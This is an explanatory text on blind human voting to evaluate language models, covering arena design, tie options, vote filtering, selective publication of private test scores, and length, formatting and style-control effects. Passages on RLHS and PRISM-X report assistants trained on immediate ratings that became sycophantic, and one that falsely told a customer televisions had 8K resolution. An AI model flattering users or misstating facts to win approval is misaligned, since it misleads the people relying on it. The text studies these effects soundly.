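Software then removes the models' names from the answers, file names and hidden file properties such as "author". A name is easy to miss. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the file names but chose not to edit the content. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name in its work, and clues from each model's style also remained.

Next, the software gives each answer a random code and separately stores the key, the list that matches codes to models. If an organiser who talks to the annotators can open the key, the study is no longer double-blind. Voters can also read the web page's source code, so it shouldn't contain image names like "gemini_017.png", and the codes shouldn't follow a pattern, such as odd numbers for one model.

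The software also randomly assigns each model to the left or right slot, and it should do so before either answer arrives. If the page puts the first answer to arrive on the left, the faster model will nearly always be there and get any advantage the left slot has.

Both answers should appear at the same moment. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese voting site whose users strongly preferred models that answered quickly over models that spent time reasoning first. People in a hurry may reasonably want a fast answer, but the votes then measure waiting time as well as quality. Zheng and colleagues added a separate mode for patient users, which hides each model's written reasoning until after the vote. Holding back the faster answer would remove the difference in speed completely, but it would make every voter wait for the slower model.

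When the voter clicks, the software records the choice, both answer codes, their slots, the time and an anonymous number for the voter. Researchers need the slots to check for position bias later, and the times to look for rushed votes or a change in standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes Arena's public log from August 2024, which identifies voters by a scrambled version of their network address. This is only a rough guide to who voted, because everyone in an office may share one address and one person may use several.

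The software then locks the vote so that voters can't change it after they see the models' names. Knowing the names can bias analysts too, so the team should set its rules for discarding votes before anyone sees which model wrote which answer.

The site should show the names to the voter, or the analyst decode the results, only after that. Arena's video comparisons, which at first ran on the chat service Discord, let several people vote on the same pair and revealed the names after the second vote. Later voters could see which model was which, so Arena counted only votes cast before the names appeared.

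A short rehearsal can catch many of these faults. The evaluator adds a fake model that always answers "banana" and has a few colleagues vote on 20 pairs. If the fake model wins any of them, the software has probably mixed up the codes, slots or votes.

### A public arena

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and decide for themselves what makes an answer better. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear immediately after each vote, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. The site then draws new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Otherwise the visitor would know which models were answering the next prompt.

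Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking.

Arena had about 2 million votes by October 2024, but published totals for June 2026 differ widely. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million comparisons. *Arena owns model feedback loop*, Sacra's profile for investors, reports 82 million votes and 10 million visitors a month. The two totals may include different kinds of vote.

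Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies. Constantin reports that this service began in September 2025 and was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. Because Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, outsiders have good reason to want its rules and data to be public.

Some of Arena's votes now come from people who didn't set out to compare models. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models. Arena began counting these votes in May and reported that they were biased toward the left-hand answer and toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat.

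The second advantage could be familiarity bias, since the visitor had just been reading answers in that company's style. But a model may also continue a conversation better when a closely related model began it. Arena corrects for both advantages by adding terms similar to the slot bonus to the Bradley-Terry model. If the related model does write a better continuation, the correction removes a real difference in quality along with any bias.

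### Closed panels

In a closed panel, the organisers choose the prompts and the people who judge the answers. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early example, in which 2,186 people made 243,337 judgements of 20 models. The questions covered 17 kinds of task, such as coding and poetry, and later 12 academic subjects. Crowdworkers and members of the public compared pairs of answers, while on-site annotators gave each answer one to three stars on five criteria. The researchers hid the models' names, assigned tasks at random and repeated about 2% of them to check for consistency.

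The on-site annotators did best, with an average accuracy of 89%. Members of the public varied widely, and the least consistent gave matching verdicts on only 30% of repeated tasks. But "accuracy" here meant closeness to the average score, which included scores from GPT-4, so an annotator who spotted a mistake that everyone else missed would count as inaccurate. The on-site group also gave star ratings while the others compared pairs, so the gap may be due as much to the task as to the people.

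GDPval is a more recent panel with 220 public tasks from 44 occupations, and its graders judge work from their own occupations. They read the request and any attached files, rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explain their choices in writing. In the main results, each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with a human professional's work. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so ranking one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

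Two graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half a match. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In about 23% of these ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work. The most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker, and about 3% of ratings called it catastrophic, distinctions that a win rate alone would not show.

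A public arena and a closed panel suit different questions. Arena's visitors know what they meant by their prompts and whether the answer helped, and their new prompts keep the test current. But usually only one person judges each pair of answers, so an analyst can't tell a careless vote from an unusual need. A panel can measure disagreement because several people judge the same work, and its experts can catch errors a visitor would miss. But its results apply only to the tasks the organisers chose, and it collects judgments slowly. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, which would take more than 1,000 hours at GDPval's pace.

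### What a tie means

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Arena's visitors chose "tie" in 18.7% of votes and "both are bad" in 17.0%. A "tie" vote means the voter saw little difference between the answers, while "both are bad" means the voter found neither acceptable.

The records in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* support this distinction. As visitors became harder to please, votes shifted from winning answers to "both are bad", while the share of ties hardly changed. Rising standards also hid the models' progress from anyone who tracked only the "both are bad" votes. An average model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" received 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

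Tang and colleagues found that ties were more common on easy prompts and about 35% more likely on the prompts with the most objective answers. Ties were less common on the most subjective prompts. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and both models say Lima, the voter has little reason to prefer either answer, even if one model is better at harder tasks.

Tang and colleagues probably counted "both are bad" votes as ties, since ties made up 30 to 40% of their data and Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons together account for about 36% of votes. Combining the two could weaken the measured link between ties and easy questions, because easy questions should produce more pairs of good answers and very hard ones more pairs of bad answers. Analysing the two kinds of vote separately would show whether the link is stronger than it looks.

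The buttons offered may also affect how often voters call a tie. Zheng and colleagues let voters rate an answer "better" or "much better", which made six options.

| Vote | Sample from Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| One answer wins | 64.1% | 85.1% |
| Tie | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| Both bad | 17.2% | 6.3% |

Zheng and colleagues think the extra options caused most of this difference, because a hesitant voter can express a mild preference. But their users were mainly Chinese speakers from outside the technology world, about two-thirds of their prompts asked for information, and the site offered different models. A site could isolate the effect of the extra options by randomly showing some visitors four options and others six.

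If the extra buttons lead undecided people to guess, the site gets fewer ties but more random error. Arena's converted chats have a "skip" button, and Arena discards the skipped comparisons, so every counted vote from these chats has a winner. This makes the ranking simpler to calculate but leaves out the cases where the choice of model made no difference.

### Checking for careless and dishonest votes

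A public arena can't interview its voters, so it looks for problems in the votes. Arena blocks bots and limits the daily votes from each network address. It also caps the number of votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Its filter for conversations that might reveal a model's name catches less than 4%.

In September 2025, Arena added a filter for people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. It compares a person's votes with everyone else's on similar match-ups. Someone who clicks at random will choose a weak model over a strong one far more often than other voters do. The filter works best for people who vote a lot, but most visitors have cast only a few votes.

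Disagreement alone is a poor reason to discard someone's votes. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, yet they agreed very little. A filter that removed people who disagreed with the majority would have removed careful voters. The researchers suggest comparing people's overall rankings of the models instead, since voters who differ on single answers often agree on which model is better.

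In simulations, careless votes moved some models by five places in the ranking, but the three models tested together made up less than a tenth of the appearances in the data. A model with many more votes should be harder to move by chance.

Closed panels have more options, such as repeated items and attention checks, because the organisers know who is voting and can replace anyone who stops paying attention. A public site could ask for written reasons, but that would probably discourage many visitors from voting.

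### When fair votes produce an unfair ranking

A ranking can mislead even if every vote is blind, shuffled and honest. For example, a company might enter ten copies of the same model in an arena under ten codenames. If each copy gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and a third of the votes are ties, the ten scores will differ by luck alone. If the company then publishes only the highest score, it will overstate the model's true strength by about 14 points on average.

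*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that Arena's rules allowed companies to test different versions of their models privately. Its researchers found 27 private models from Meta on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. Companies saw the scores of their private models and could release only the best one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

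The researchers also tested this by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies' scores were within the margin of error of each other, but four other models ranked between them. A company that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that random error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

How much a company can gain is disputed. The paper's simulation of private testing gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The platform, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

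Arena's number is about right if only luck is involved. Under the same assumptions as the ten-copy example, the top-scoring of 50 identical models would be rated about 12 points too high after 3,000 votes. But companies test versions that really differ, and if one version is 40 points more popular with Arena's visitors, new votes won't remove that lead.

Arena sees this as a benefit because testing helps companies find and release their best model. Critics worry that the version Arena's visitors like most may not be the best for other purposes. With Llama 4, for example, Meta entered a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it then added the version that the public could download.

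Private tests also give companies data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that this result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters, because an AI judge decides the winners on ArenaHard.

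LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The critics' evidence shows that a few companies used private testing far more than others, but not that LMArena refused anyone who asked.

The researchers made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules of 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

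| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the company sees a private score. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the result. |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies can test several versions, with no fixed limit beyond the system's capacity. |
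| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | Arena gives reasons for retiring a model but sets no equal shares. |
| Choose match-ups that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with more for new and leading ones. Arena reweights the votes to correct for this. |
| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list of retired models. |

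Arena has therefore become more open about removals but still allows private testing. Since September 2025, its main response to selective publication has been to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model under a codename before releasing it. The label stays until the model has enough new votes.

The label helps with errors caused by luck. In the example of the ten copies, 2,000 new votes would reduce the 14-point error to about 5 points if Arena combined them with the original 1,000. Using only the new votes would remove the error. Arena has restricted a score to newer votes at least once. In July 2026, several of its rankings switched to counting only votes from 1 July onwards for Claude Fable 5.

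The rules also cover customised models, but only when a company wants a leaderboard score shortly before a model's release. The company must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model.

Under either rule, readers don't learn how many versions a company tried. Publishing that number would help even if the private scores stayed secret. If readers knew that a model was the best of 27 versions, and how many votes each version had received, they could estimate how much of its lead might be luck.

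## Does a blind, shuffled vote find the better answer?

Suppose a voting platform does everything right. The names stay hidden, the slots are random, and the voters are honest. Model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and most people would conclude that A writes better answers. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. Apart from chance, a vote depends only on the content of the answers, the models' names and the slots.
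2. Blinding removes the effect of the names.
3. Shuffling puts each model in each slot about equally often, so the slots favour neither model.
4. A real difference in win rate therefore comes from content.
5. What voters like in the content is what makes an answer better.
6. The model that wins more votes therefore writes better answers.

Blinding and shuffling mostly work, though blinding can fail when voters recognise a model's style, and shuffling leaves some distortion when position effects are strong. But no precaution can make voters prefer the better answer, because they may respond to any part of an answer's content, including its headings, tone and mistakes.

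Whether voters like what makes an answer better also depends on what "better" means. If it means the answer people prefer on first reading, the claim is true by definition, but a leaderboard then shows only that preference. Someone choosing a model for legal research needs to know whether its answers are correct. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, treats the winning answer as the one that suits the user's own preferences, not as the correct one.

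### Length and formatting

People usually prefer longer answers. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues looked at the first answer from each of four models, before the conversations went in different directions. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. If four answers were otherwise equally popular, an extra 100 characters would raise one answer's share from 25% to about 34%.

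The answers were short, so 100 characters was a big difference. The ordinary model's first answers averaged 306 characters, and those of the two models trained on participants' ratings averaged 355. Since each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, the extra 49 characters would multiply them by about 1.25. The model trained on everyone's ratings had 1.31 times the ordinary model's odds of being chosen, so length could account for most of its lead. The personalised model had 1.46 times the ordinary model's odds, and it kept a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for length.

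Other studies have found the same preference with longer texts. In the seven-language PRIMEAPE comparisons, Mikhailov and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for AI judges. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people to compare the chatbots' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

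People don't always prefer longer answers. Mittal and colleagues examined votes on chatbots' answers to programming questions and found that people preferred shorter explanations of code, while AI judges preferred longer ones.

Formatting is harder to study because formatted answers are usually longer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. When an answer had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival (a unit based on how much this difference usually varies), its odds of winning were 27% higher. That figure fell to 19% when the researchers also accounted for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they added length and features of the language. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds would mean a win rate of about 53%.

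Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In an analysis that included only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But users decide whether to keep chatting, so the two groups may have differed in their questions or tastes.

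### Confidence and flattery

A confident tone can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found factual errors in more of the answers than the crowdworkers did. The gap was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers in the models' normal tone, and 22 for assertive ones.

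The models in that study date from 2023, and today's models make different mistakes. But the experiment changed the tone deliberately, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation from arena votes. A model told to sound unsure also writes shorter answers with fewer claims, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of tone.

The best recent figures on flattery come from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model grade each chatbot's side of the conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy, which they define as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement, and specificity, meaning concrete advice that fits the user instead of platitudes. They estimated that, with length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a participant rating 4.88 points higher out of 100, and an extra point of sycophancy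 with a rating 2.25 points higher.

People rewarded both useful detail and flattery, but they rewarded detail about twice as strongly. Models trained on people's ratings scored 0.46 points higher on specificity and 0.50 higher on sycophancy, which suggests that the extra specificity raised their ratings by about 2.2 points and the extra sycophancy by about 1.1. Training a model to win votes may therefore make it both more specific and more sycophantic.

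*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges favoured vague and flattering answers more strongly than human annotators did.

### Errors that voters miss

Voters can also overlook errors in answers with an ordinary tone. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting something in the user's request lowered it much less. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that crowdworkers and experts were similarly lenient towards factual errors when they compared deliberately flawed answers.

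*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a more recent test. Researchers generated two similar answers to each of 100 factual prompts, then changed one to three facts in one of them by hand, such as a date or a name, while trying to keep the style the same. Three annotators called a tie 18% of the time and chose the more accurate answer in about 77% of the remaining cases. Of all verdicts, roughly 63% favored the accurate answer and 19% favored the one with planted errors.

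A single vote is therefore an unreliable fact check, but many votes together would still rank the accurate model first. It would win about 72% of votes, counting ties as half. If voters who miss the error choose at random, they only reduce the accurate model's lead. But they can reverse the result if something else about the inaccurate answer, such as its tone or length, attracts them.

Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators judge truthfulness separately from overall quality. The annotators called a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons but on overall quality in only 13.8%, so in most comparisons they preferred one answer even though they saw no difference in truthfulness. That is reasonable when both answers are correct and one is easier to follow, but a high win rate may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy.

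### Why a correlation isn't yet a bias

A longer answer may win because it is better. Suppose someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. One answer is "Replace the washer." The other also says to turn off the water first, which tools to use, and how to find a washer of the right size. Most people will choose the second, and it would be odd to call that a bias towards length. It would be fair to call it one if the second answer only repeated "replace the washer" in five different ways.

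Some evidence fits the idea that voters favor longer answers for their information rather than their length. In the Compar:IA data, one standard deviation more length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones. An extra sentence probably adds more information to a two-line answer than to a two-page one. But voters who simply like long answers could also care less about extra length once both answers look long enough.

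Votes also agree fairly well with tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. In *RSI Arena*, the rank correlation between voters' ratings and progress on 12 benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between Compar:IA's ranking and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, for the 38 models that appeared in both. If voters responded only to layout, their votes would be unlikely to match those tests so well, unless better models also produced better layout.

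When votes and benchmarks disagree, the voters are sometimes right. The *RSI Arena* chatbot with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth out of ten with voters. It often reasoned for so long that it reached the site's limit, and the site then made it give a final answer. Voters judged the answers they received, which were often short or forced.

Separating the effect of presentation from that of quality requires an experiment. An arena could randomly show some voters an answer with bold formatting and others the same answer without it. If the bolded version won more often, the formatting would be the cause. Length is harder to test because extra words usually add information, but researchers could add only sentences that repeat what the answer already contains.

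Even a clear result would need interpreting, because bold text could make an answer more useful by helping readers find the right step in a repair guide, or worse by making them trust a false claim.

### Style control

Some arenas try to remove the effect of presentation with statistics. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the best-known method, style control, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The article first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* in August 2024. Arena has used the method in its default ranking since May 2025.

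Style control adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, in much the same way as a slot bonus:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sᵢ − sⱼ) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]))

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length, headings, lists or bold text. Each γ (gamma) is the weight of that feature, which the analyst estimates from the votes together with the models' strengths. For length,

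z₁ = (length of i − length of j) / (length of i + length of j)

Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it proportional. A 20-token gap becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The analyst then rescales each z so that the weights are comparable.

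A difference in answer length can reverse a ranking. Suppose voters compare models X and Y 1,000 times. In 800 comparisons, X's answer is twice as long, and X wins 480 (60%). In the other 200, the answers are equally long, and X wins 96 (48%). Overall, X wins 57.6% of the comparisons, which puts it about 53 points ahead of Y on the arena scale.

We now add a length term. When the answers are equally long, z₁ is zero, so the 48% reflects only the difference in strength, which is −0.08 in log-odds. When X's answer is twice as long, X's log-odds are 0.41, so the extra length adds about 0.49. The style-controlled ranking uses only the difference in strength, so X is now about 14 points behind.

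Whether the new ranking is fairer depends on why X's answers were longer. X may have repeated the question and added an unnecessary summary, and voters mistook the length for effort. In that case, style control would have removed a bias. Or perhaps the 800 prompts needed detailed instructions, which X gave and Y left out, while the other 200 needed only a short reply. Style control would then have penalized X for being complete. The votes would be the same in either case, so the formula would give the same result.

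Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The same concern applies to LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended the method to the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. A friendly tone may be a trick to win votes or part of a good answer to someone who is upset.

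The weights can also be unstable. The table compares the weights Arena published in 2024 with those from the two rounds of *RSI Arena*, held only days apart.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Lists | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headings | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Bold text seemed to affect votes in the first round but not in the second. Each round had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes, so chance could explain much of the change. Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so it is hard to tell from the votes which of these features voters liked.

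### How far rankings move

Style control can erase a lead at the top of a leaderboard. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot scored 1,182 and the best version trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. With style control, their ratings were nearly equal, at 1,094 and 1,095.

The agent's chatbot and NVIDIA's were nearly level again in the second round, at 1,061 and 1,054. But when Huang and colleagues arranged 65 extra comparisons between them, voters chose NVIDIA's 39 times and the agent's 18 times. (Some of these comparisons involved web search, and the ratings exclude those.) The two results are compatible because the ordinary rating estimates which chatbot people choose, while the style-controlled rating estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting.

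The changes on Compar:IA were larger. When Zilinskas and colleagues looked at the live ranking on 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the new order more plausible because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top.

A better test is whether style control brings the ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking with seven benchmarks and found that controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with every one. The correlation with the Epoch index fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The margins of error all included no change, so style control may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the models matched to the index, so we can't tell from this test whether their moves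 were right.

The result also depends on which features the analyst includes. Adding length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure to the formatting controls moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places and lowered the correlation with the Epoch index further, to 0.64. A varied vocabulary was one of the strongest correlates of winning, but it may come from using the right technical terms, which is not really a matter of style. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the ordinary and adjusted rankings side by side. Ranking high in both is stronger evidence that a model is good than a high rank that depends on a particular adjustment.

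### A question the voter can't check

Suppose a tenant asks how many days they have to challenge an eviction notice. Answer A gives 28 days in a confident tone, with a neat list of steps. Answer B gives 14 days, with advice to confirm the date with a housing charity. The correct figure is 14, but few voters know that.

Blinding and shuffling can work perfectly here, and the difference in votes will come from the content. But the most important part of the content, the number of days, can't influence a voter who doesn't know the right number. Suppose a share d of voters spot the error and choose B, and the rest choose the more confident answer 60% of the time. Then

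B's share of the votes = d + 0.4(1 − d)

Suppose answer A contains an error that answer B avoids. Every voter who spots the error picks B, but only 40% of the others do. If 10% of voters spot the error, B gets 46% of the vote. B wins only if more than one voter in six notices, and collecting more votes wouldn't help because it doesn't change the share of voters who notice.

If the model that sounds sure is usually right, voters who follow its tone will often choose correctly without knowing the answer. Relying on this is risky, because in Hosking and colleagues' experiment a one-line instruction was enough to make a model sound more authoritative.

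A leaderboard averages over many prompts, and voters can check the answers to some of them. A programmer can run the code, for example, and a cook can see that a recipe has no oven temperature. The tenant's question is therefore a stronger objection to using votes for law or medicine than for writing or everyday advice.

### Advice that pleases now and harms later

Even a voter who spots every false statement can choose the worse advice. Suppose someone wants to put their savings into a café and asks two models about the plan. One answer praises the idea and suggests names. The other points out that the rent is more than the café is likely to earn in a good month. Neither contains a false statement, and the first is more pleasant to read, so the person might vote for it and wish a year later that they had followed the second.

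In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of this problem with a shopping assistant. They scored each purchase by its result. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 scored 0.8.

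The researchers then trained the assistant on ratings given straight after each conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant said two of the three options had it when none did. When the assistant was instead trained on ratings given after the raters saw the result of the purchase, it said that no option was suitable.

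The raters in this training were AI models playing customers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. Liang and colleagues did test the finished assistants on people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the assistant trained on ratings given after the results.

Research with people also suggests that a pleasant conversation may not bring a lasting benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which some participants talked to an AI that tried to build a relationship with them and others talked to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more during a conversation, but this benefit faded over repeated conversations and didn't lead to better wellbeing. That isn't the same as harm, but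 a vote at the end of the first conversation would have reflected the better mood without showing that it faded or that wellbeing didn't improve.

### What fact checks, experts and later votes add

For the tenant's question, the most direct remedy is a separate fact check. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators saw the correct answer and could also say that neither answer was acceptable or that they couldn't judge. An evaluator could also publish error rates next to win rates. Someone choosing a model for legal work might then prefer a model that wins 45% of votes and makes errors in 3% of its answers to one that wins 55% and makes errors in 12%.

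Different people should do the voting and the fact-checking, because an overall impression can affect judgements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. A fact check also needs a reliable source, and for many open-ended prompts there isn't one. Checking facts wouldn't have helped the café owner, because both answers were true.

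Expert voters can help too, but they may not know what the user wanted. For *Search Arena*, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons that users had voted on. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The disagreements could come from users' mistakes or from experts misreading what the users wanted.

Sixty-eight per cent may also be close to the highest agreement we could expect between experts and users, since experts can hardly agree with users much more often than users agree with themselves. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices at the same rate, although the match is partly a coincidence because the two studies treat ties differently. It makes sense to let the person who asked decide which answer was more helpful and have an expert check whether it was correct.

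*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that an immediate judgement can mislead when an answer's consequences take time to appear. To catch advice that goes wrong later, an evaluator could ask people to vote again after a month. Some would change their minds anyway, so a second group that acted on neither answer should also repeat the vote. If 45% of the people who followed the advice changed their vote and 32% of the second group did, following the advice might account for about 13 percentage points of the switching.

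A person can also follow only one piece of advice, so the café owner who opens the café never finds out how the year would have gone without it. The evaluator could instead give each person one of the two answers at random and compare how the two groups are doing a year later. This would test the advice much better, but it would no longer be a side-by-side vote, and a new model might replace both of the tested ones before the results came in.

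Liang and colleagues' method avoids the wait by having a language model simulate what happens next and showing the rater the result. The simulation may be wrong, but if it runs without the assistant's sales pitch, the assistant can't improve the predicted result by making the product sound better than it is.
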